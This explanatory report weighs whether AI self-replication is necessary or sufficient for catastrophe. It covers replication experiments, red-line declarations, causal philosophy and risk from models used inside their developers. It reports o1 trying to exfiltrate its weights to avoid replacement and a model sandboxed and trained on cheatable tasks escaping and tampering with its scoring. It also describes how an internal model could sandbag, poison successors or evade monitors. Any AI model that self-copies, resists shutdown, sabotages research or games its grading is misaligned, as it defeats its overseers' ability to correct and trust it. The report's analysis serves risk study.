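# Is self-replication necessary or sufficient for an AI catastrophe?

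## What it means for an AI system to copy itself, and why that became a red line

In AI risk research, self-replication means that an AI system creates a separate running copy of itself without human help. Since 2017, scientists, government ministers and campaigners have included it in lists of possible AI dangers. Several of these lists call it a "red line", a capability that no system should reach or an act that none should carry out. The lists reflect a fear of catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the future. The argument over self-replication concerns both kinds of harm defined in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025): "catastrophic" harm, which reaches about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and "existential" harm, from which humanity never recovers its full potential.

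People disagree about whether self-replication belongs on such lists, partly because they can mean different things by "replication". It can mean a company starting another thousand copies of its own product, a program following an order to install itself on a second machine, or a system copying itself to a place where the people in charge of it cannot reach it. Some of these are far more dangerous than others, and the public statements do not always distinguish them.

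### Weights, instances and computing power

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text, and they store what the model has learned. They are kept in ordinary files, which anyone with access can copy. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested downloadable models ranging from under two billion weights to 123 billion. They count models with about 14 billion weights as small enough for a personal computer.

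Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can run it, but the weights do nothing on their own. Each running copy is called an instance, and one set of weights can support as many simultaneous instances as the hardware can handle.

An instance by itself only produces text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a second program, the scaffolding. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this usually works: the scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can take, the model writes out its next action, the scaffolding executes that action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. A model with scaffolding around it is called an agent. So when people speak of an AI system copying "itself", they mean copying its weights and scaffolding together.

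The developers of the best-known commercial models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send text to those servers over the internet. An agent built on such a model could install and run its scaffolding on another computer. The result would look like a copy, but both agents would still depend on the same remote model. Pan and colleagues give this as their main reason for testing downloadable models. They point out that if OpenAI switched off the server behind its o1 model, an agent running on o1 and its supposed replica would both stop. Some of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built could hand parts of their work to new "subagents". This is not replication either, because the agent only opens more conversations with the same copy of the model.

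### Self-replication, self-exfiltration, and the wider ability

The Fudan group's working definition of self-replication is that an AI system autonomously creates "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device to which it has access. "Autonomously" means that the system plans and carries out the copying without human intervention. "Running" means that the copy is switched on and able to take instructions, so transferring the files is not enough. "Separated" means that the copy survives if the original stops. The copy must have the same functionality because a full copy could make further copies, whereas some other model installed by the system could not.

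The definition also assumes access to the second device. It doesn't cover how the system would find such a device in the outside world, pay for it, or keep it running when somebody objects.

Self-exfiltration is when a model moves its own weights out of its developer's systems without permission. It overlaps with self-replication, but either can happen without the other. A system that starts a working copy of itself on another machine in the same company's data centre has replicated but has not exfiltrated itself. A system that sends its weights to outside storage has exfiltrated itself, but there is no second instance until something loads those weights onto suitable hardware. If an outsider steals the weights, the model has done neither, although the developer may be no better off.

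People also confuse self-exfiltration with an agent's escape from a closed test environment. The agent's actions then reach the outside world, but its weights may still be on the developer's server. The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that the public should demand an answer to that question after every such escape, though its author thinks a loss of weights unlikely. If the weights haven't left, the developer can stop the agent by switching the model off.

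The broadest of the three terms is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treat a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
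- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Self-replication in the Fudan sense is only part of the third item. The other items, which the Fudan definition assumes, would let a population of copies keep going against opposition. ARA in this sense does not require self-exfiltration. METR's researchers left it out on purpose because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone had already stolen or leaked the weights. In outline, their threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm would come about, was that such a system might run for years as thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their earnings on growing in number, on training better successors, or on crimes such as ransomware and blackmail at a scale no human gang could manage. The agents they tested in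 2023 could complete only the easiest of twelve preparatory tasks.

### Who makes the copy, and on whose authority

People make most copies of AI models. Every widely used commercial model runs as many instances, because one instance can serve only so many customers, and the developer starts and stops them as demand changes. Deployment is sanctioned when the owners of a system have approved its use. It is internal when the developer uses the model for its own projects, such as writing code for the next model, even if the public can use that model too. Nobody regards these copies as self-replication, however many there are.

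A system may also copy itself because someone instructed it to, as in the main Fudan experiments. The researchers asked each system to replicate itself without telling it how, and 11 of the 32 systems managed it. This shows that some systems can copy themselves when told to, but leaves open whether they would do so without being told.

The remaining case is a copy that a system makes against the wishes of its principals, the people with authority over it, who include its developers, operators and users, and those who oversee them. Pan and colleagues built a separate scenario for this case, in which the system was busy with an unrelated task and came across signs that humans meant to shut it down. An earlier example appears in OpenAI's safety document for o1, a 2024 model, in a passage that the software developer Willison quotes on his blog. Testers had planted memos saying that the model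 was due for replacement and was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers and users did not intend. In 2 per cent of cases, o1 tried to exfiltrate files that stood in for its weights and to overwrite the new model. If such a copy got away and kept running, it would be a rogue agent, an AI system outside the control of any person or organisation.

The distinction between instructed and unauthorised copying can be unclear, because an AI's principals, such as its developer and its user, may want different things. If a criminal downloads a model and orders it to spread, the copying follows the user's instruction but breaks the developer's terms. The result may be as hard to stop as a rogue agent, even though a person is still giving the orders.

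### The ability and the act

An AI system has the ability to copy itself if it could do so when told to. Its propensity to copy itself is how likely it is to do so unprompted. Both are distinct from an actual instance of copying.

Kinniment and colleagues aimed to measure what models could do, rather than what they were inclined to do. The models sometimes refused a task, as their developers had trained them to, and the human overseers overrode the refusal so that the run could continue. In one run, a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, the overseers did this ten times, for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. Under such a test, a model can count as able to do something it would almost never do if left alone.

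A system's ability to copy itself is also hard to establish. The METR researchers stressed that their results described the particular agents they had built and put no upper limit on the underlying models, because someone could later train a model further or write better scaffolding for it. Pan and colleagues make a similar complaint about the reassuring results that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published on their own models. The companies had not released enough detail about their scaffolding for others to repeat the tests, and the Fudan group saw full replication in systems built on models that ranked well below the companies' on public leaderboards. The two sets of tests also used different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Anyone who writes a rule about what a system "can" do has to specify which tools the system gets and how much effort the testers put in.

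A rule against the ability to self-replicate applies while a system is still in the laboratory, before any copy has escaped, but it also covers systems that would never copy themselves unasked. A rule against the act of self-replication allows those systems, but it is broken only once a copy exists, and by then the copy may be out of reach. The ability can also serve as a proxy for the danger people care about because it is easier to measure.

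### Four statements and their wording

Pan and colleagues trace the question of whether a machine could reproduce itself to the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. It entered the modern debate on AI rules with the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It does not ban self-replication or the ability to do it, and it covers only systems designed for the purpose, so a general-purpose model that picked up the ability along the way would fall outside it. Pan and colleagues summarise the principle as a warning that self-replication and self-improvement are sufficient for AI to outsmart humanity one day, but the text its signatories endorsed contains no prediction.

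The Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, was the first of the four to speak of red lines. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that 24 people signed it in March 2024, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" as the first of five red lines. No system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ban extends to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". This wording prohibits the ability itself, and FAR.AI read it the same way in its account of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on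 AI Red Lines*, which says the scientists wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can replicate autonomously.

The words "and assistance" make the Beijing line stricter than it first appears. The Fudan systems had approval, since the researchers had asked them to replicate, but they had no help, so they crossed the line if the statement is read literally.

Later texts are looser. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, reproduced in full in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The statement covered both ability and inclination but banned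 neither. According to the UK government, the ministers agreed to work together on thresholds at which such risks would become severe. Unlike the Beijing scientists, the World Economic Forum (2025) proposed a ban on the act itself, giving "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour to forbid.

The fourth text is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which civil society groups launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but does not mention replication. The wording that people quote comes from the questions and answers on the campaign's website, which give as one example a ban on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This again bars the ability itself, although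 the campaigners say they endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They credit the example to Chinese and American scientists, but it omits the Beijing statement's requirement of human assistance.

None of these texts makes clear whose approval counts. "Explicit human approval" could come from the developer, a regulator or the criminal in the earlier example, and the rule would be different in each case.

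The emphasis has lately shifted from copying to self-improvement, which the Beijing scientists had put in the same sentence. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on 24 September, AI Safety Connect and the two organisations that manage the Global Call urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also warned of AI that could build itself without human control, and none of the four guardrails he proposed explicitly covers replication. Self-replication is still among the Global Call's examples, though, and some developers' safety policies include thresholds for it.

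Critics of this red line argue that the most dangerous AI systems may never copy themselves, because people will already be running them in huge numbers and trusting them with sensitive work. They also argue that a system that can copy itself but do little else is a small threat. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made an early and clear version of this case in a 2024 comment. He called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) overrated for models of roughly human ability, compared with the threat of AI systems subverting important human institutions from within.

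## What "necessary" and "sufficient" would mean for AI catastrophe

One can put the critics' case as two claims, that self-replication is not necessary for an AI catastrophe and that it is not sufficient for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the textbook account of these terms. When a sentence of the form "if p, then q" is true, the truth of p is sufficient for the truth of q, and the truth of q is necessary for the truth of p. For example, if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk, so being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

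Self-replication is necessary for an AI catastrophe if every such catastrophe involves it, and sufficient if a catastrophe follows whenever it occurs. If it were necessary, a ban that always worked would remove the whole risk, and governments would need no other safeguards against AI catastrophe. If it were sufficient, the first case of self-replication would lead to catastrophe, and preparing to contain it would be useless.

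The claims that self-replication is necessary or sufficient for an AI catastrophe need a definition of replication. If any self-copying counts, sufficiency already looks doubtful, because the Fudan systems copied themselves when told to and no catastrophe followed. If only a population of copies that nobody can ever stop counts, sufficiency is true almost by definition, since such a population is itself a lasting loss of human control over something. This report uses a definition between these two, uncontrolled replication, in which a system copies itself against its principals' wishes and the copies run beyond their reach for a while, whether or not anyone eventually removes them. The claims also need a time limit, such as the end of the century, because otherwise a believer in sufficiency could always answer that the catastrophe hasn't come yet.

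Probabilities let us treat necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. P(replication | catastrophe) is the probability that uncontrolled replication occurs, given that a catastrophe occurs, and P(catastrophe | replication) is the probability that a catastrophe occurs, given that uncontrolled replication occurs. Replication is necessary when the first probability is 1 and sufficient when the second is 1. Values below 1 express degrees of necessity and sufficiency. Medical researchers already use the words this way. *Quantifying degrees of necessity and of sufficiency in cause‐effect relationships* sets out a method for measuring how far a factor is necessary or sufficient for an outcome such as disease or cure.

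The two probabilities can differ greatly. *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship* (Jung, 2021) gives the example of tuberculosis. Nobody develops the disease without the bacterium, so the bacterium is strictly necessary. But a large share of South Koreans carry it and very few of them are ill, so it is far from sufficient.

### The four combinations

Replication and catastrophe can each occur or not, which gives four combinations. It is easy to imagine at least one scenario for each.

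| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled replication | A model copies itself onto computers in many countries. Attempts to remove it fail, and the copies go on to cause mass death. | A model copies itself onto a few hundred rented computers and makes money by fraud. The companies that own the computers find the copies and delete them. |
| No uncontrolled replication | A model that never leaves its developer's servers gains power over the people and systems meant to oversee it, and nobody wins that power back. | Companies run millions of approved copies of their models. Some of these cause accidents and losses, but people remain in charge. |

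Self-replication is necessary for an AI catastrophe if no such catastrophe can happen without it, and sufficient if it always leads to one. One credible counterexample is enough to refute either claim. A terrorist could kill millions with a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, without any copy of the system escaping. A system could also copy itself and escape, but be too incompetent to pay for its computers and shut down before it caused a catastrophe.

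So the critics are right on the strict reading, but the same argument would rule out almost any other candidate for a red line. Misalignment is not necessary, because people can misuse a system that does just what they ask, and it is not sufficient, because a misaligned system may be too weak to do much. The theft of a model's weights also fails both tests. If every factor fails, the test can't help anyone decide which factors to worry about. Epidemiologists met this problem long ago. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* includes a table of rival definitions of "cause" with the main criticism of each. One defines a cause as something without which the effect cannot occur, and another as something with which the effect must occur. The criticism of both is that only very few diseases would then have a cause.

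### Smoking and lung cancer

Smoking is the standard example of a cause that is neither necessary nor sufficient. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) estimates that it is a cause of about 90 per cent of lung cancer deaths in high-income countries. The remaining deaths show that it is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, since lung cancer kills only about 16 to 20 per cent of American men who are still smoking at 50 and carry on. Smoking is still a major cause of lung cancer, and stopping by the age of 50 cuts the risk of dying from the disease by about two-thirds.

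Tobacco companies have tried to draw a similar conclusion in court. They point out, correctly, that not every long-term smoker gets lung cancer and not every lung cancer patient has smoked. Jung reports that they use these facts to argue that a patient must prove that he or she would probably have stayed healthy without cigarettes. Jung answers that a disease can have many causes without any one of them being weaker as a result.

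The comparison shows that "neither necessary nor sufficient" is a poor reason to dismiss a danger. It doesn't show that self-replication resembles smoking. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers and non-smokers for decades, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes with and without replication. A critic could also argue that campaigns against smoking make sense because smoking contributes to nine in ten lung cancer deaths. If it contributed to only one in twenty, a health ministry that made smoking its first target would be neglecting the other nineteen. Some critics of the red line think replication is closer to this second case, and the claim that it is neither necessary nor sufficient doesn't support or undermine their view.

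### Mackie's account of a cause

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie describes causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Suppose experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know it was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They know it was not sufficient either, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good automatic sprinkler in the right place. On Mackie's account, they mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Other sets could also have produced a fire, but none of them was present on that occasion.

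Mackie called such a factor an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". Formally, A is an inus condition of a result P if there are an X and a Y such that

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. For the fire, A is the short-circuit and X is the inflammable material together with the missing sprinkler. Y covers the oil stove and every other way of starting a fire.

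For AI, let A be uncontrolled replication. X might be that the copies have harmful aims, that they are capable of mass harm, and that people fail to remove them in time. Y is every route to catastrophe that doesn't need replication. A ban on replication blocks "A and X" but does not block Y. Improving people's ability to find and delete rogue copies also blocks "A and X" because it removes part of X, just as a sprinkler would have saved the house without any change to the wiring.

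Mackie adds that the factor may be replaceable, since some other factor K might combine with the same X to produce the same result. With AI, people could make the copies instead of the system itself. If criminals steal a misaligned model's weights and run them on thousands of machines, K is the theft, and the result is much the same population of copies. A ban on self-replication alone would not prevent this.

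Mackie also points out that a question about causes is incomplete until we know which cases it compares. He calls this range of cases the causal field. If "What causes influenza?" is about human beings in general, the answer includes the virus. If it is about people already exposed to the virus, the answer must be whatever separates those who fall ill from those who don't. People who argue over replication may have different fields in mind. Among all futures with advanced AI, replication may explain few of the catastrophes. Among futures in which a misaligned system already exists and its developers are trying to switch it off, the ability to run somewhere else could decide the outcome.

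It is still easy to qualify as an inus condition. The house's electricity supply qualifies as well as the short-circuit does, and Mackie's formula does not weight the different sets of conditions. Epidemiologists have a similar scheme, the sufficient cause model. *Unraveling Causality* separates the question this model answers, "why does it happen?", from the question "what if?". Anyone considering a ban is asking the second question, which takes quantitative estimates to answer.

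### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Uncontrolled replication occurs in 200 of them, catastrophe occurs in 100, and both occur in 30. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled replication | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| No uncontrolled replication | 70 | 730 | 800 |
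| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three probabilities follow from the table:

- P(catastrophe | replication) = 30 / 200 = 15%
- P(catastrophe | no replication) = 70 / 800 = 8.75%
- P(replication | catastrophe) = 30 / 100 = 30%

In this imaginary world, the critics are right that replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. Seventy per cent of catastrophes happen without replication, and 85 per cent of futures with replication avoid catastrophe. Even so, a future with replication is about 1.7 times as likely to end in catastrophe as one without it.

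Now suppose that governments enforce a perfect ban on self-replication, and that the 200 futures in the top row then become exactly as dangerous as the other 800. Each would still have an 8.75 per cent risk, so 17.5 of them would end in catastrophe by routes that don't involve copying. The ban would therefore prevent 12.5 of the 30 catastrophes in the top row and reduce the overall risk from 10 per cent to 8.75 per cent.

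The result depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without replication. Suppose that 30 of the 200 futures with replication still end in catastrophe, but only 8 of the other 800 do, a rate of 1 per cent. If the ban lowered the rate in the 200 futures to 1 per cent as well, they would produce 2 catastrophes instead of 30. The ban would then avert 28 of the 38 catastrophes, or about 74 per cent, up from an eighth in the earlier example, even though P(catastrophe | replication) is still 15 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about what an escaped system would do and still disagree about the red line, because they disagree about the dangers that remain when nothing escapes.

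### Whether anyone holds the strong view

The Fudan group came closest to claiming that self-replication is strictly necessary for an AI catastrophe. Its first paper on the subject, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), begins by calling successful self-replication without human help "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings". Taken literally, this means self-replication is necessary for AI to outsmart people, which might happen without a catastrophe. The paper's experiments, in which two AI systems made working copies of themselves on request, could not have established this, because they tested whether systems can copy themselves and not whether a dangerous system would need to.

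Pan and colleagues attribute to the Asilomar principles the view that self-replication and self-improvement together are enough for AI to outsmart humanity. Principle 22 is not a prediction, and it joins the two abilities with "or", so replication alone would bring a system under it. Its requirement of strict control measures would also have little point if replication guaranteed disaster. The preceding principle, as the Future of Life Institute published it, calls for efforts against AI risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a danger can have a high expected impact without being necessary or sufficient for catastrophe. California's legislators later copied principle 22 word for word into a resolution, *California ACR 96* (2023), which also contains no claim of sufficiency.

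The Fudan group's own predictions are weaker than its summary of Asilomar. The group predicts that a chain of copies "may finally lead to" an AI species beyond human control, that an AI system would very likely take over other devices if somebody gave it the keys to them, and that people would eventually lose control if the worst-case risk stayed unknown to society. Each prediction depends on a condition, such as access to the keys or public ignorance, and these conditions belong in Mackie's X. On this reading, the group treats replication as one part of a dangerous set of conditions, which is much easier to defend than the claim that replication is "essential".

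The other red-line texts give even less support to the strong view. The scientists in Beijing listed replication or improvement as one of five red lines, which would be odd if they believed that every catastrophe required it. A critic who refutes strict necessity and strict sufficiency has therefore refuted only one word in an abstract and a loose paraphrase of a 2017 principle. Most supporters of the red line can accept that refutation and keep their position.

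### How much of the risk, and whether replication adds to it

Once both sides grant the strict claim, they still have to settle how much of the total risk depends on replication. The shares of risk due to different causes do not have to add up to 100 per cent. Jha illustrates this with British shipyard workers who breathed asbestos dust. Asbestos made lung cancer about ten times as likely, smoking did the same, and men exposed to both were about 100 times as likely to get it as men exposed to neither. Of 100 lung cancer deaths among smokers who worked with asbestos, 90 would not have happened without the smoking, and 90 would not have happened without the asbestos. AI risks could combine in the same way. If the worst outcomes need a misaligned system and also need it to spread, then most of the risk may be due to misalignment and most of it may also be due to replication. In that case, it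 would be true that misalignment is the real problem, but this would not be an argument against the red line.

The other open question is whether replication adds risk or only accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar". Lambert's contributions may make any seminar good, in which case his presence is the reason why it was good. Or he may say little but have a knack for picking good seminars, so that his presence is only a reason for thinking that it was good, and bringing him to a dull seminar would not improve it. Pan and colleagues make both kinds of claim about replication in a single sentence, calling it an essential step and also "an early signal for rogue AIs".

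The invented example fits both readings. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 futures have careless developers and the other 800 have careful ones, and that replication makes no difference to the danger in either group:

| | Futures | With replication | Catastrophes with replication | Catastrophes without replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developers (30% risk) | 200 | 80 | 24 | 36 |
| Careful developers (5% risk) | 800 | 120 | 6 | 34 |
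| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 70 |

The totals are the same as before, so P(catastrophe | replication) is still 15 per cent and P(catastrophe | no replication) is still 8.75 per cent. But futures with replication are now more dangerous only because careless developers let more systems escape. A ban that stopped the copying but didn't reduce the carelessness would avert no catastrophes. At the other extreme, if none of the 30 catastrophes would have happened without replication, the same ban would avert all 30. The figure of 12.5 depends on the assumption that the 200 futures with replication are otherwise like the rest, which cannot be checked from the table.

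Forecasts have the same ambiguity. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* project brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. By the end, the median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown.

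Both groups treated replication as evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, and neither needed it to be necessary or sufficient for one. The worried group would be somewhat less worried if no such finding came, because years of progress would have passed without the dangerous abilities appearing. That reasoning would hold even if copying itself did no harm. Replication can therefore be a useful warning sign without being a cause of harm, but a ban on it prevents harm only to the extent that replication contributes to that harm. This depends on whether escaped copies could do anything that the same system could not do from its developer's servers.

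## Danger from inside the developer's own systems, without self-copying

A model that escaped from its developer would have to find computers to run on, pay for them and avoid discovery, whereas a model working inside the company already has computers and owners who want it to keep running. Critics of the red line on self-replication argue from this difference that if a misaligned model could do as much harm from its developer's servers as from anywhere else, stopping it from copying itself would remove little of the danger. Ngo's 2024 comparison between autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and AI systems that subvert institutions from within suggests something similar.

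*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "scheming" system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, could gather access and resources while its developer uses it for AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government policy discussed what could go wrong once AI does much of the work of building AI. One of its co-authors, Xudong Pan, is also the first author of the Fudan replication studies, so a person can worry about both self-copying and danger from inside the developer's systems.

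Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers give their most capable models computing power, access to code and research work, often before anyone outside can use them.
2. A misaligned model in that position already has most of what an escaped copy would have to steal or earn.
3. It could use the position to corrupt later models, the research meant to make them safe, or the company's security.
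4. A catastrophe could follow even if no copy of the model ever left the company's machines.

If each step is possible, self-replication is not strictly necessary for a catastrophe. Showing that the red line covers only a small part of the risk also requires the steps to be likely.

### How much research developers hand to AI

In February 2026 Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, which it had deployed internally before release. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its staff used the model in research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products, and some of this work ran without a human operator. By August the company also had a model that it did not intend to release. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that this model appeared to be more powerful than Claude Mythos, Anthropic's top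 line. Stix and colleagues had predicted that developers would keep a growing number of their best systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems were in service. The unreleased model is consistent with that prediction, but one case does not establish a trend.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its own work Claude does. *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's shared codebase at over 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But a model can write all of the code without leading any of the research, if an engineer decides what to build and checks the result. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a more direct estimate of Claude's role in research, saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.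 People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Speed is a third measure. Anthropic said in August that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

Clymer and colleagues define a threshold that these numbers could be compared with. They say AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a lab would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic's estimate of its speed isn't enough to tell whether the company has reached that point, because nobody can say how much losing half of those employees would slow it down. In February Anthropic said that Claude did no critical part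 of the research process without frequent human participation and review. Most of the growth in work that Claude leads came after that statement, so it may be less accurate now.

The first step of the argument therefore holds for at least one leading developer, by its own account. It is harder to know how far it holds elsewhere. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in public information about how companies use their own systems, which they regard as a problem in itself.

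### Resources without freedom

A model in internal use needs none of the abilities that METR counts towards ARA, because the developer pays for the chips, loads the weights and repairs whatever breaks.

Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come through use inside the company, because that is where its models are likely to get many of their most powerful tools and permissions first, where large amounts of computing power are easiest to reach, and where sabotage could do most to change the course of AI development. It judged that if Opus 4.6 copied its weights out, obtained computing power and kept running, this would be less likely to lead to catastrophic or irreversible harm than most of the other routes it examined. An escaped model might well shut down because it ran out of money or made a technical error. Anthropic also suggested that catching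 a model in an escape attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would raise it.

This is useful support for the critics because it comes from a company that has to plan for both dangers. But the judgement covers only one model in February 2026, and it depends partly on that model's weakness at running itself. A more capable successor might do much better outside the developer's systems, so the ranking could change.

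An internal model has resources, but it is constrained by monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic lists freedom from these as the main thing a model would gain by escaping. People read the internal model's work, automatic monitors scan its transcripts, and a few unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead the developer to withdraw or retrain it. To carry out a complicated plan, a misaligned model would have to avoid obvious mistakes, keep its plans out of its written reasoning and judge correctly how closely people were watching each time. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was not reliable enough to do this.

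The second step of the argument therefore depends on how good the monitoring is. The company's own evidence on this is mixed. In February its automatic monitors did not cover every internal use, and it had not tested the monitoring system from end to end. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. Since April, the company had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Measures like these make escape harder, but they do less to stop a model that stays where it is and deliberately does its assigned work badly.

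All of this assumes that the model is misaligned. Anthropic reported no sign that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals it pursued consistently across settings, although it could not rule out lapses in unusual circumstances. Arguments about escaped copies usually rely on the same assumption, but the argument about internal danger may need a slightly weaker version of it. Anthropic's account of sabotage also covers models that pursue harmful goals only occasionally and models that make innocent mistakes where the stakes are very high. An escape that nobody ordered would probably require more sustained intent.

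### Sabotage of later models

Clymer and colleagues describe three kinds of sabotage that an internal model could attempt. If it writes training data, it could hide dangerous knowledge or goals in the data. If it helps with safety experiments, it could falsify the results or insert bugs that slow the work. If it grades other models, as in the training method Constitutional AI, it could fail to report harmful behaviour.

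These differ a lot in difficulty. The easiest is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poor work. Each act is simple, such as writing a buggy program or wasting a week on an unpromising idea. To cause a catastrophe, though, the model would have to do this very often and keep its safety work from looking suspiciously worse than its other work. Anthropic estimated in February that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time it took to carry out a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in every critical stage. The company presents this limit as reassuring, and it may be for a single experiment, but a fourfold delay across safety research would be serious if work on more powerful models continued at full speed.

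Planting goals in a successor is harder. The saboteur has to add enough bad data to change the next model but not so much that someone investigates, and ordinary training on good data would work against the planted goals. Anthropic automatically filters much, but not all, of its training data, and staff check samples by hand. The company also notes that a single conversation could not produce enough bad data.

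Anthropic's experience with its own training offers indirect evidence about this danger. Its models learn partly by practising on automatically scored tasks, which the company calls environments. In April 2026 it froze changes to these environments for about a month because flaws were appearing faster than its staff and tools could fix them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings that were correct.

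The company then ran an experiment to find out what would have happened without this quality control. It trained a model of the same class as Opus on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

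These flaws were accidents, not sabotage by another AI system. The experiment still makes such sabotage more plausible in one respect, because a limited set of bad tasks was enough to make a model behave much worse, and human reviewers had already missed tasks of this kind. But the damage was easy to see, whereas a saboteur would want a successor that behaved well in every test and badly later. The experiment gives no reason to think that such a model is easy to produce.

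### From sabotage to catastrophe

The last step, from sabotage to catastrophe, is the most speculative. Anthropic describes the eight routes in its risk report as intermediate events that could make a catastrophe more likely, not as catastrophes themselves. It gives priority to sabotage that could raise the probability of a catastrophe by about half or more. If the risk without sabotage were 2 per cent, for example, such sabotage would raise it to about 3 per cent or more. On this view, internal sabotage multiplies other dangers, so its importance depends on how large they already are.

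For the later catastrophe, Clymer and colleagues consider a point at which AI agents can rapidly improve AI systems until these could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By "rapidly" they mean, for example, in a year, with help from only a handful of people of ordinary technical skill and less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training. They stress that this point may never come. If it did, governments might learn of it late. In 2025, when Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British government institutes assessed models before external release but had no mechanism for tracking what companies used internally. Stix and colleagues similarly fear that very fast internal progress could give a company or its AI systems enough unnoticed power to disrupt democratic institutions.

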